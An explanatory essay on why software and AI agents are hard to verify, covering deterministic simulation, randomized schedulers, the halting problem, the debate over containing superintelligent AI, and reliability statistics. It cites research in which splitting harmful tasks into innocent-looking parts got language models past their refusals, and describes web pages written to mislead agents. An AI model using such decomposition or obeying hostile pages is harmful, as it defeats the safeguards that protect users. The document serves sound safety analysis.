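FoundationDB's developers had to write their code in a special programming language to make this possible. The company Antithesis does something similar for ordinary software by simulating the computer underneath it. Pshenichkin's *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?* describes time as the main difficulty. An addition always gives the same result but doesn't always take the same time, and a small delay can change which of two messages arrives first. Antithesis therefore hides the real clock and gives programs inside the simulation a virtual time that depends only on what the simulated machine has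 done so far.

Counting completed instructions is the obvious way to measure that, but the counter in Intel's processors was wrong about once in a trillion instructions, and the engineers had to work around the error. They also restrict each simulated machine to one processor core, because several cores running at once would interleave their steps in uncontrolled ways. Threads still take turns on that core, but Antithesis controls the scheduler that decides which one runs, and can deliberately deny a thread processor time. Random seeds enter through a controlled channel.

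A fixed seed made GMP's primality test unsafe because attackers could predict the random draws. A fixed seed does no harm in these simulations, since the testers are themselves looking for bad orderings, and they change the seed for each simulation.

Replay makes a known failure repeatable, but it doesn't rule out others. The simulator also chooses orderings with its own probabilities, so a fault that appears in one simulation per million may be more common or rarer in use. And a simulation finds only the errors its checks can detect. *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), from the makers of TigerBeetle, a database designed to be deterministic, points out that tests through a system's public interface can miss violations of its internal rules.

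### Random schedules with a guaranteed chance of finding a bug

Testers can also choose the ordering at random, with known probabilities. The simplest method is to flip a coin before each step to decide which thread runs next, but this works badly. Suppose a bug appears only if thread A completes 100 steps before thread B takes its first. The coin would have to land the same way 100 times in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

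The scheduler in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) makes far fewer random choices. The method relies on the *depth* of a bug, the smallest number of ordering constraints enough to trigger it. If a program crashes whenever one thread uses an object before another has created it, the bug has depth 1. The counter's lost addition has depth 2, because A must read before B writes and B must read before A writes.

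To look for bugs of depth d in a program with at most n threads and k steps, the scheduler does the following:

1. Give the n threads a random order of priority.
2. Pick d − 1 random points among the k steps.
3. Always run the highest-priority thread that is able to run. When execution reaches one of the chosen points, move the current thread below all the initial priorities.

For the counter, k is 4 and there is one change point. Suppose A has the higher priority. If the change point falls after the first step, A reads 0 and drops below B. B reads 0 and writes 1, and then A also writes 1. If the change point falls at any of the other three points, A writes before B reads, and the result is 2. The same holds with A and B swapped, so each run exposes the bug with probability 1/4.

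Burckhardt and colleagues proved that, for any program, one run finds a given bug of depth d with probability at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1))

The factor 1/n is the chance that one particular thread gets the lowest starting priority. Each of the d − 1 change points has a 1/k chance of falling on the step where it is needed. These choices are independent, so the probabilities multiply. For the counter, the bound is 1/(2 × 4), or 1/8. The actual probability is twice that, because the bug can arise in two symmetrical ways.

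For two threads, 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, the bound is 1/(2 × 1,000), or one in 2,000 runs. A thousand independent runs could still have about a 61% chance of missing such a bug, but 6,000 would miss it less than 5% of the time, and 10,000 less than 0.7%. At depth 3 the bound falls to one in two million. The method is useful because many real bugs are shallow. If only one of all the possible complete schedules triggered a bug, no random scheduler could guarantee a reasonable chance of finding it.

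The researchers ran several programs with known bugs a million times under heavy load, which is the usual way to look for such faults, and a million times with their scheduler. The table gives the share of runs that exposed the bug:

| Program | Heavy load | Random priorities | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pbzip2, a compression tool | 0 | 0.701 | 0.0001 |
| Dryad, a system for distributed computing | 0 | 0.164 | 0.00002 |
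| Work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Splash-Barnes, a benchmark | 0.0074 | 0.4916 | 0.5 |

A million runs under heavy load exposed no bugs in three of these programs, including one whose bug the new scheduler exposed in most runs. In the last row, the tool fell slightly short of its guarantee. It sometimes lowers a thread's priority to stop the program from getting stuck, a step the proof doesn't include. The tool also found new bugs in Firefox and Internet Explorer.

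As with Miller-Rabin, the guarantee holds because the testers make the random choices themselves. It applies to the input and maximum bug depth they chose. It gives the chance of finding a bug during testing, which may be unrelated to how often users will encounter that bug.

### Combining unknown choices with known probabilities

Many systems contain both random draws and choices that nobody can assign a probability to. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) represents them separately. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross et al., 2026) defines it as a set of states in which somebody picks an action, and the next state is drawn from that action's probability distribution. On a slippery grid, for example, the action "right" may lead to the intended square with probability 0.8 and to a neighbouring one otherwise. If we fix the choice of action in every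 state, only chance is left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

Now suppose that an unknown scheduler chooses between two ways of running a job, one that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 30% of the time. We can say only that the risk is between 10% and 30%. To get 20%, we would have to assume that the scheduler picks each option equally often, and we have no grounds for that. If our tests all happen to run under the safer option, we will see a failure rate near 10% no matter how many we run.

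The range of failure probabilities widens over several steps. If the job has three stages and the scheduler chooses again at each, a model checker finds the worst case by working backwards. Before the last stage, the highest probability of failure is 0.3. Before the second it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and before the first it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.657. Taking the safer option each time gives 0.271, so the job fails with a probability between 27.1% and 65.7%. In general, the model checker averages over the random outcomes of each action, then takes the highest or lowest result among the actions available in each state.

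It also matters whether an adversary can learn the bases before picking a number. With Miller-Rabin, the adversary has to pick the number before the program draws a base, whereas with the old GMP library the adversary could work out the bases first.

### Other people's choices in an agent's environment

An agent's decoder computes probabilities for its token choices. Much of what happens around the agent, including what other users do, has no known probabilities, as with the scheduler. Suppose two support agents each read that a customer has $100 in credit, and each then pays out $100. This is the same lost update as in the counter example, but the gap between reading and writing is longer because a language model may spend seconds or minutes producing text. A database can prevent the double payment if the tool's designer has set it up to treat the check and the payment as one indivisible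 step.

Attackers choose their actions to cause failures and repeat whatever works. A test on a thousand ordinary web pages gives no probability for a page written to mislead the agent. Service providers change search rankings, interfaces and even the model on their own schedule. Where users' habits are stable, measured frequencies can serve as probabilities for a while. For attackers, only a worst-case assumption is justified, even though the worst case may be so bad that the calculation offers little reassurance.

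Researchers have begun to apply probabilistic model checking to language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a framework for checking a model that picks each action from the current state alone. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain. Most agents keep a growing record of what they have done, which makes the number of possible states far larger.

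Work on whole agents is at an early stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests requirements such as keeping the probability that an agent reads data before authenticating below 0.01. Of the studies it includes, only ProbGuard treats safety as probabilistic, and none applies this kind of model checking to agents' plans. ProbGuard uses a Markov chain and bounds the estimation error at a stated confidence level. But a Markov chain cannot represent a choice without assigning probabilities to its outcomes. If researchers fit one to recorded runs, they average over whatever users, attackers and services did during those runs, which produces the unjustified 20%.

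The survey also mentions AgentGuard, which builds an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent is running. An MDP can leave other people's choices open, but its worst case covers only the actions in the model. If an attacker does something that the designers did not include and that did not occur in the recorded runs, the calculated limit no longer applies.

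## The halting problem: fixed programs that no general method can predict

A model checker can determine what a program may do if it can search all of the program's states, but no such search works for programs in general. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof concerns deterministic programs whose code we can read in full, so the difficulty doesn't come from randomness or hidden code.

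### A program that contradicts its checker

Turing asked about stopping, but the argument is easier to follow with a forbidden action. Suppose somebody has written a checker called `will_delete`. Given the text of any program, it always finishes, and it correctly answers "yes" if that program would ever delete a certain database and "no" if it would not. The checker itself deletes nothing. We could then write this program:

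```
program contrary:
    answer ← will_delete(the text of contrary)
    if answer = "yes" then stop
    else delete the database
```

If the checker answers "yes", `contrary` stops without deleting anything, so the answer was wrong. If it answers "no", `contrary` deletes the database, so the answer was also wrong. If it never answers, it isn't the checker we assumed. So no such checker can exist. The construction is also possible in practice, because a program can obtain its own text by copying the part of memory that holds its code (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*).

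Anybody can predict what `contrary` will do by running `will_delete` on it and reversing the answer. A second checker could handle `contrary` correctly, but we could then write another program that contradicts the second checker. Every checker therefore fails on at least one program, although for any given program, some checker gives the right answer.

Random draws do not help here, although they did in testing for primes. Pérez-Acle (2026) shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a randomised checker that was right with probability at least two thirds on every program could be turned into a deterministic one. The deterministic checker would work through the possible sequences of coin flips until sequences with a combined probability above one half had led to the same answer. That answer must be right, because wrong answers have a combined probability of at most one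 third.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s to almost every question about what programs do. *Rice's theorem* states that if some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has the property. Behavioural questions include whether a program will ever delete anything and whether two programs always give the same results. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word DELETE, which a simple search can answer.

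*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof. It starts with a program q that has the property being checked, and assumes that a program that runs forever without producing anything lacks that property. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.) For any program T, we can build a new program that silently runs T and, if T stops, does whatever q does. The new program has the property exactly when T stops, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem.

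The trouble isn't confined to programs that refer to themselves. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that starts from a different known result, that no method can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Pérez-Acle has a short example, in which the forbidden action is opening a safe:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, …
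    if n is not the sum of two primes then open the safe
```

This program will keep the safe closed forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, with no known exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. In a trial of a million steps, the program checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and left the safe closed. If the program ever opens the safe, a long enough trial will show it, but no trial of any length can show that it never will.

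### Chaos and pseudo-random numbers

Deterministic programs can also be hard to predict in milder ways. In the map x → 4x(1 − x), which the biologist Robert May studied, each value fixes the next one. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one millionth:

| Step | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
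| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.106097 | 0.002092 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.909 |

The difference doubles at each step on average, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. A formula gives the value after n steps directly, as sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x₀), where x₀ is the starting value, but it magnifies an error in x₀ just as much as the step-by-step calculation does. Forecasting a million steps ahead would require knowing x₀ to about 300,000 decimal places. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so after about fifty steps the computed value is useless as an estimate of the exact one. Ladkin and colleagues point out that using more digits only postpones the problem.

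Rough predictions are still possible. The value always stays between 0 and 1, and from almost any starting point it spends a third of a long run below 0.25.

A pseudo-random generator is meant to have no shortcut for predicting its output, even for someone who knows the seed. For the generators in everyday use, this is not proven, but attempts to find a shortcut have failed. Suppose a script deletes a database if the millionth number from seed 3 is below 0.001. We can find out whether it will by generating a million numbers, which takes a moment. If we don't know the seed, we can still estimate the risk at about one in a thousand. We can do neither for the Goldbach program, which has no fixed step by which the question is sure to be settled.

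### An agent handed an unfamiliar script

Suppose a coding agent finds a script online that is meant to delete old log files. The agent, or a checker that reviews scripts before they run, has to decide whether this one is safe. Searching the text for delete commands will miss a script that assembles the command from pieces, and it will flag a script in which the command can never execute. A language model may judge the script better, but it is also a program, so it will fail on some scripts too. A trial run on a copy of the system shows only what the script did that time.

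Some requirements are harder to check than "never delete the database". Pérez-Acle compares three that an agent's operator might reasonably impose:

| Requirement | Can a method confirm every breach? | Can a method confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by watching | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
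| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

For the second requirement, two reports that agree so far may differ later. If one report is shorter, an observer who can't see inside the program doesn't know whether the program has finished or is still running slowly. For the third, an unanswered request may be answered in the next minute, and the next request may go unanswered even after a thousand have been answered.

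*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a tool on the user's input and, if the tool returns a result, runs a dangerous program. The agent's own rule fits in three lines and never gets stuck, but whether the agent does harm depends entirely on whether the tool finishes. If the tool can run arbitrary programs, no method can decide that for every input.

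A list of approved tools does not solve this if it includes an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. The agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data while using only approved tools. Many coding agents have access to an interpreter through Python or a command line.

### Claims that AI is unpredictable in principle

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. It calls the machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows them otherwise. The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary program T and then carries out a harmful action. This combined program does harm exactly when T stops, so a method that could decide for every program whether it will harm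 anyone would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

That result is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can supply any program's input. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. They accept that we use smartphones daily without a formal guarantee of safety, and that engineers have verified restricted programs, for example in train scheduling. But they think such restrictions would make a superintelligent machine useless for problems like epidemics and poverty.

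Under their definition, containment must prevent harm without blocking harmless actions, so leaving the machine switched off wouldn't count.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge disputed the inference that because no method can predict every program, none can predict a particular machine. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and we don't call them unpredictable in principle. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

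CSER is right about the logic, since being able to run any program doesn't make a machine's behaviour undecidable. A Python interpreter can run any Python program, and we know exactly what it will do with `print("hello")`. The same objection applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, which argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But an agent that downloads and runs unfamiliar scripts comes close to what Alfonseca and colleagues assume, unless someone restricts its tools.

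*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. It argues, without relying on the halting problem, that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions could make the same decisions. That person would then be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

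This argument leaves out prediction by copying. Even a weak player can predict a deterministic chess program's next move by running a second copy with the same settings. Prediction without such a copy may well be impossible, and Yampolskiy's examples support this weaker claim. The developers of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, did not know which moves it would make, though they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and quotes the view that as a system becomes more intelligent, we become less sure of its actions but more sure of the outcome.

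We can limit a program's behaviour without predicting it. If ordinary code rejects every illegal move a chess program proposes, the program will never play one, however surprising its legal moves are. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility" therefore doesn't follow.

### What a checker can still do

The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program in a general-purpose language, always finishes, is never wrong and gives a definite answer about the program's entire future. Dropping any one of these conditions makes some form of checking possible.

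Engineers often need a proof about only one program or a familiar kind of program. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that researchers have built many tools for proving that programs stop, despite the theorem. It tests language models on the same task and requires any model that predicts a program will run forever to supply evidence that a machine can check. This is a sensible way to use a fallible model, because the check doesn't depend on the model being right.

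Programs that defeat a simple test also seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden action. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length, excluding programs whose status could not be settled. But these programs were random, and people often write programs that wait. For example, a script that deletes old backups on 1 January will pass any short test run in June.

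A time limit makes the question decidable. To find out whether a script will delete anything within an hour, we can run it for an hour on an isolated copy of the system. No checker can always be right and always be much faster than running the script, because we can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, with the same time limit, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of eight checkers. Only one checker was right about the program written against it, and that checker simulated the program for the full time allowed.

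Limited memory also makes the question decidable, since a deterministic program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. But a program with 300 bits of memory can be in 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Franco and Gershenson obtain a similar result for agents. Suppose an agent remembers only its last 20 observations, each a digit from 0 to 9. A checker that can only watch what the agent does may have to try more than 10²⁰ situations to be certain, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion a second. Reading the agent's code helps with many agents, but no method is fast for all of them unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true.

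A checker may also answer "unknown", and the system can treat that as a refusal. Linux does this with eBPF, which lets users add small programs to the core of the operating system, but only if its verifier can prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, the supplier has to provide the proof, and the recipient only checks it. But such checkers reject some harmless programs, including one that runs the checker on its own code and opens the safe only if the checker approves it. A checker that never approves an unsafe program must reject this one, so the program never opens the safe.

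That program has no practical use, but crude checkers reject useful ones too. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on very small machines, approving only those with no forbidden instruction anywhere. The rule approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Melo and colleagues propose that engineers build systems only from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, so in principle one could check every input of a fixed size, though an input of 100 bits already has about 10³⁰ possible values. It takes less computation to run a judging program on each output and replace any output it rejects with a safe default. Putting the network in an agent's loop can remove the guarantee that the whole system stops, so they would add a step counter that forces it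 to end. They note that a system guaranteed to stop can still be unsafe, but that its safety becomes decidable.

Judging each output separately is not enough if harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues in which language models refused 88.3–96.4% of harmful tasks when given them whole. The models refused only 5.5–16.6% when the researchers split the tasks into innocent-looking parts and sent them in separate sessions. The proof therefore has to cover the combined steps as well as each step, and somebody has to define "harmful" precisely enough for a program to test it.

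The operator may not need to predict whether the script that is supposed to clear out log files will delete the database. If the script runs under an account without permission to delete the database, and the permission system works, the script cannot delete it, whatever code it contains.

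## The dispute over statistics for deterministic software

Engineers who can't predict a program's behaviour by reading it usually test it, and they want to estimate a failure rate from the results, such as "less than one failure in a thousand runs". Some engineers object that a deterministic program can't have a failure rate, because on any given input it either always fails or never does. Safety standards also differ on this. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, engineers cannot use software failure rates in a safety assessment the way they use hardware failure rates. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, has a table of how many failure-free runs support each claimed rate.

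### The case against failure rates

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) makes the strongest published version of the objection. Metal parts corrode, crack or leave the factory slightly defective, and engineers can measure how often this happens. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are design errors present from the first day, and something either triggers them or doesn't, so on this view a program's reliability is either 1 or 0.

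Two of their examples show how a good record can mislead. One program adds 1 to a counter on every run, and gives a wrong output when the counter exceeds 65,535 and returns to zero. It will pass 65,535 tests in a row and fail the next one. The other program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. In both cases the probability of failure is 0 for a long time and then 1, so the tests have no constant failure rate to estimate. Adding up the hours of many copies doesn't help, because a million copies that each run for an hour can't reveal a fault that takes two hours to appear.

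### A fixed program with varying inputs

Ladkin and colleagues reply that a deterministic program can have a failure rate because its inputs vary. Each input arrives with some frequency, and the failure rate is the combined frequency of the inputs on which the program fails. In the Therac-25, for example, the software skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass, but the operator pressed "set" at a moment unrelated to that cycle, so the chance of a skipped check was about 1 in 256.

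They compare this to a robot hand throwing a die in a closed room. The die obeys the laws of motion, so someone who filmed the release could in principle calculate which face will land on top, but someone who knows only roughly how the robot throws should still give each face a probability of one in six.

Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2017) makes the argument exact with a model that Jacob Bernoulli used three centuries ago. Each ball in an urn stands for one run of the program. It is labelled with the input and is white if the output was right or black if it was wrong. An input that occurs often is on many balls. Because the program is deterministic, all balls with the same input have the same colour. Running the program is like drawing a ball at random, noting its colour, putting it back and stirring. If one ball in a thousand is black, each run has a one in a thousand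 chance of failing.

Whether the urn model fits the leap-year program depends on where the program gets its dates. If people look up random days from a four-year cycle, the urn holds 1,461 balls, one of them black, and the failure rate is 1 in 1,461. If the same program instead reads today's date from the computer's clock, it works for almost four years and then fails all day. The code and the fault are the same, but the runs are no longer independent draws, so the urn doesn't describe them.

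The model also requires the program to start every run from the same state, which rules out the counter example. The frequency of each input must stay the same, and somebody must notice every failure.

The two sides partly agree, and differ mainly over how many real programs fit the urn model. Ladkin (2015) wrote in *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, part of a mailing-list exchange, that some software fits it, "not all, but some". Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory between runs. Another message in the exchange describes a fault that appears only in weather that occurs once a century. Ten years of testing would have about a 90% chance of missing it, however many copies ran, as if the black balls were stuck in a corner of the urn that nobody could reach. This is a good objection to careless testing, but it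 applies just as much to a program that draws random numbers.

### Few real systems are deterministic in practice

Ladkin and colleagues also doubt that a real system will always give the same result for the same visible inputs. For that, it would have to meet at least these conditions:

- The hardware has no intermittent faults.
- The system keeps no memory from one use to the next, which rules out databases.
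- The software has no race conditions.
- All connected systems are deterministic and keep no memory, which rules out clocks.
- No outside event interrupts a user's session at an arbitrary moment, which rules out live communications.

A database can still be deterministic in the strict sense, since the same query on the same contents can always return the same answer. But the contents then count as part of the input, and the user rarely knows all of them.

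The British Post Office's Horizon system, which kept the accounts of post office branches, shows what can happen when people assume that a computer must be right. When a branch's accounts came out wrong, the Post Office apparently assumed for many years that the sub-postmaster who ran the branch was at fault. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) reports that hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted because of faults in the software. English law presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In January 2025 the UK government opened a consultation on that presumption, titled *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

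Even a very low error rate would not have justified trusting the accounts in these cases. An accounting system that handles five million transactions a day and makes one error per million will make about five errors a day. Prosecutors look at branches where money seems to be missing, not at a random sample, so errors are much more common among the transactions they see than on average.

### The rule of three

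If a program does meet the urn's conditions, a series of successful runs puts a limit on its failure rate. Let p be the probability of failure on each run. Then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p grows. To find the value of p at which this probability is only 5%, we solve:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. The result is called the *rule of three*. After n independent runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 such runs, the limit is about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

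"95% confidence" means that a program with a failure rate above 1% would pass all 300 runs less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the tested program's failure rate is below 1%. That probability also depends on what we knew about the program before testing it.

The protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which shuts down the reactor when something goes wrong, is well suited to this method. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, explain that such a system is normally reset after each shutdown, so it always starts from the same state. Testers can also easily tell whether it worked, because every simulated incident should cause a shutdown. They ran 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand. With no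 failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is 4.6/5,000, or 0.092%, at 99% confidence.

The rule works only if there are no failures. If a test fails and the programmers fix the fault, they have a new program and must start counting again. Repeating a test of a deterministic program doesn't increase n, so if 300 tests consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, n is 30 and the limit is about 10%.

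Tests are seldom perfectly independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation instead of assuming it. This answers part of Daniels and Tudor's objection, but Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures from independence can make a significant difference to the result.

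### One failure in a billion hours

The rule also works for software that runs continuously, with hours in place of runs. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. To support a claim that software meets this target with 95% confidence, testers would need three billion hours, about 340,000 years, without a failure.

The target isn't excessive. A system that just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), and an aircraft has many such systems.

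Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, looked for ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would still take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. Running the tests faster than real time helps if inputs arrive slowly. A system that receives one input an hour, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 32 years of testing. But flight-control software typically handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

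They also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.077% after the sixth. If that trend continued, it would take 23 fixes to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to show up. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early in testing, so those that remain cause failures less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

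Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would need to run the versions for as many hours as they would a single program.

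Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, they calculate that the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After surviving 1,000 hours, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of surviving the next 9,000. Only strong evidence from elsewhere, such as the record of very similar programs, can justify more confidence.

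Daniels and Tudor agree that testing can't establish such low rates. They would rely on disciplined development and mathematical proof (Tudor's company makes a tool for this). They point out that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements. The record is impressive, but relying on it means drawing an inference from past operation, which they distrust elsewhere. It also doesn't cover errors in the requirements themselves, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, where the software correctly followed requirements that made it push the nose down after a sensor failed.

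Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems that don't depend on such extreme reliability from software. Under UK nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could not assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good it seemed. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate mechanism.

### When the inputs change

So far, the inputs in testing have had the same frequencies as those in use. To see what happens when the frequencies change, we can sort the inputs into kinds. Let tᵢ be the share of kind i in the test profile, uᵢ its share in later use, and fᵢ the probability that the program fails on an input of that kind. Then:

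```
failure rate in testing = t₁f₁ + t₂f₂ + t₃f₃ + …
failure rate in use     = u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + u₃f₃ + …
```

Suppose no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as in testing. Each term in the second line is then at most r times the term above it, so the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing. After n failure-free tests, the limit becomes 3r/n. This assumes the mix of inputs within each kind is the same in use as in testing.

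Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests covering five kinds of input. If use matches testing, the limit is 0.1%. The rarest kind accounts for only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If it rises to 10.2% of use, r is 51 and the limit rises to 5.1%. A more exact calculation gives 4.0%, still 40 times the original limit, because six successes are consistent with a program that fails on 39% of such inputs, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%. If 300 more tests of the rarest kind also passed, the limit would be only 0.22%.

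If a kind of input had no chance of occurring in testing, r is infinite and the tests give no bound. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, received a horizontal speed value too large for the space set aside for it. Ariane 4 flew a different path and did not reach such speeds, so its successful flights provided no evidence of how the software would handle them.

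The rule of three can cover an input that did not come up in the tests. If testers draw 300 messages at random from those that customers send, the rule applies to the next customer's message, even if nobody has written those words before, because the message comes from a source the testers sampled. It does not apply to messages from a source they left out.

Testers of ordinary software can sometimes learn more by looking at the code. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts the reliability bound according to how often each segment of code runs, so a new kind of input matters less if it uses only well-tested segments. This doesn't help much with a typical neural network, because it carries out the same operations on every input and only the numbers change.

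The calculation is the same for deterministic and random programs because the derivation works for any value of fᵢ. On any single input, fᵢ is 0 or 1 for a deterministic program, but it can be anything in between for an agent that may pass and fail the same task on different runs. Setting a language model's temperature to zero therefore doesn't extend its test results to new kinds of input. The Miller-Rabin test uses random draws, but its proven limit doesn't depend on a test profile.

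The central difficulty with tools that nobody planned for is that earlier tests don't cover the new kinds of input they introduce. Suppose an agent with six tools completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, which puts an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate. Its operator then connects a seventh tool, which returns a kind of text that the other six could not. The 300 tests put no limit on how often the agent will fail when it reads that text.

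If the operator knows that at most 2% of tasks will involve the new tool, and nothing else changes, the overall failure rate will stay below about 3% even if all of those tasks fail. But if the new tool can delete a database, failures in 2% of tasks are far too many. To lower that limit, the operator has to test the agent with the new tool or use a safeguard that works for every input, such as restricted permissions.

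## ACAS Xu: proofs about a small neural network for aircraft

Unlike a test, a proof can cover inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have produced such proofs for small neural networks, and their standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

Its developers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

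Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 simple units, arranged in six layers between input and output. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by fitted numbers and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the unit is *on* and passes the sum along. Otherwise it is *off* and passes along zero. A network has about 13,000 fitted numbers.

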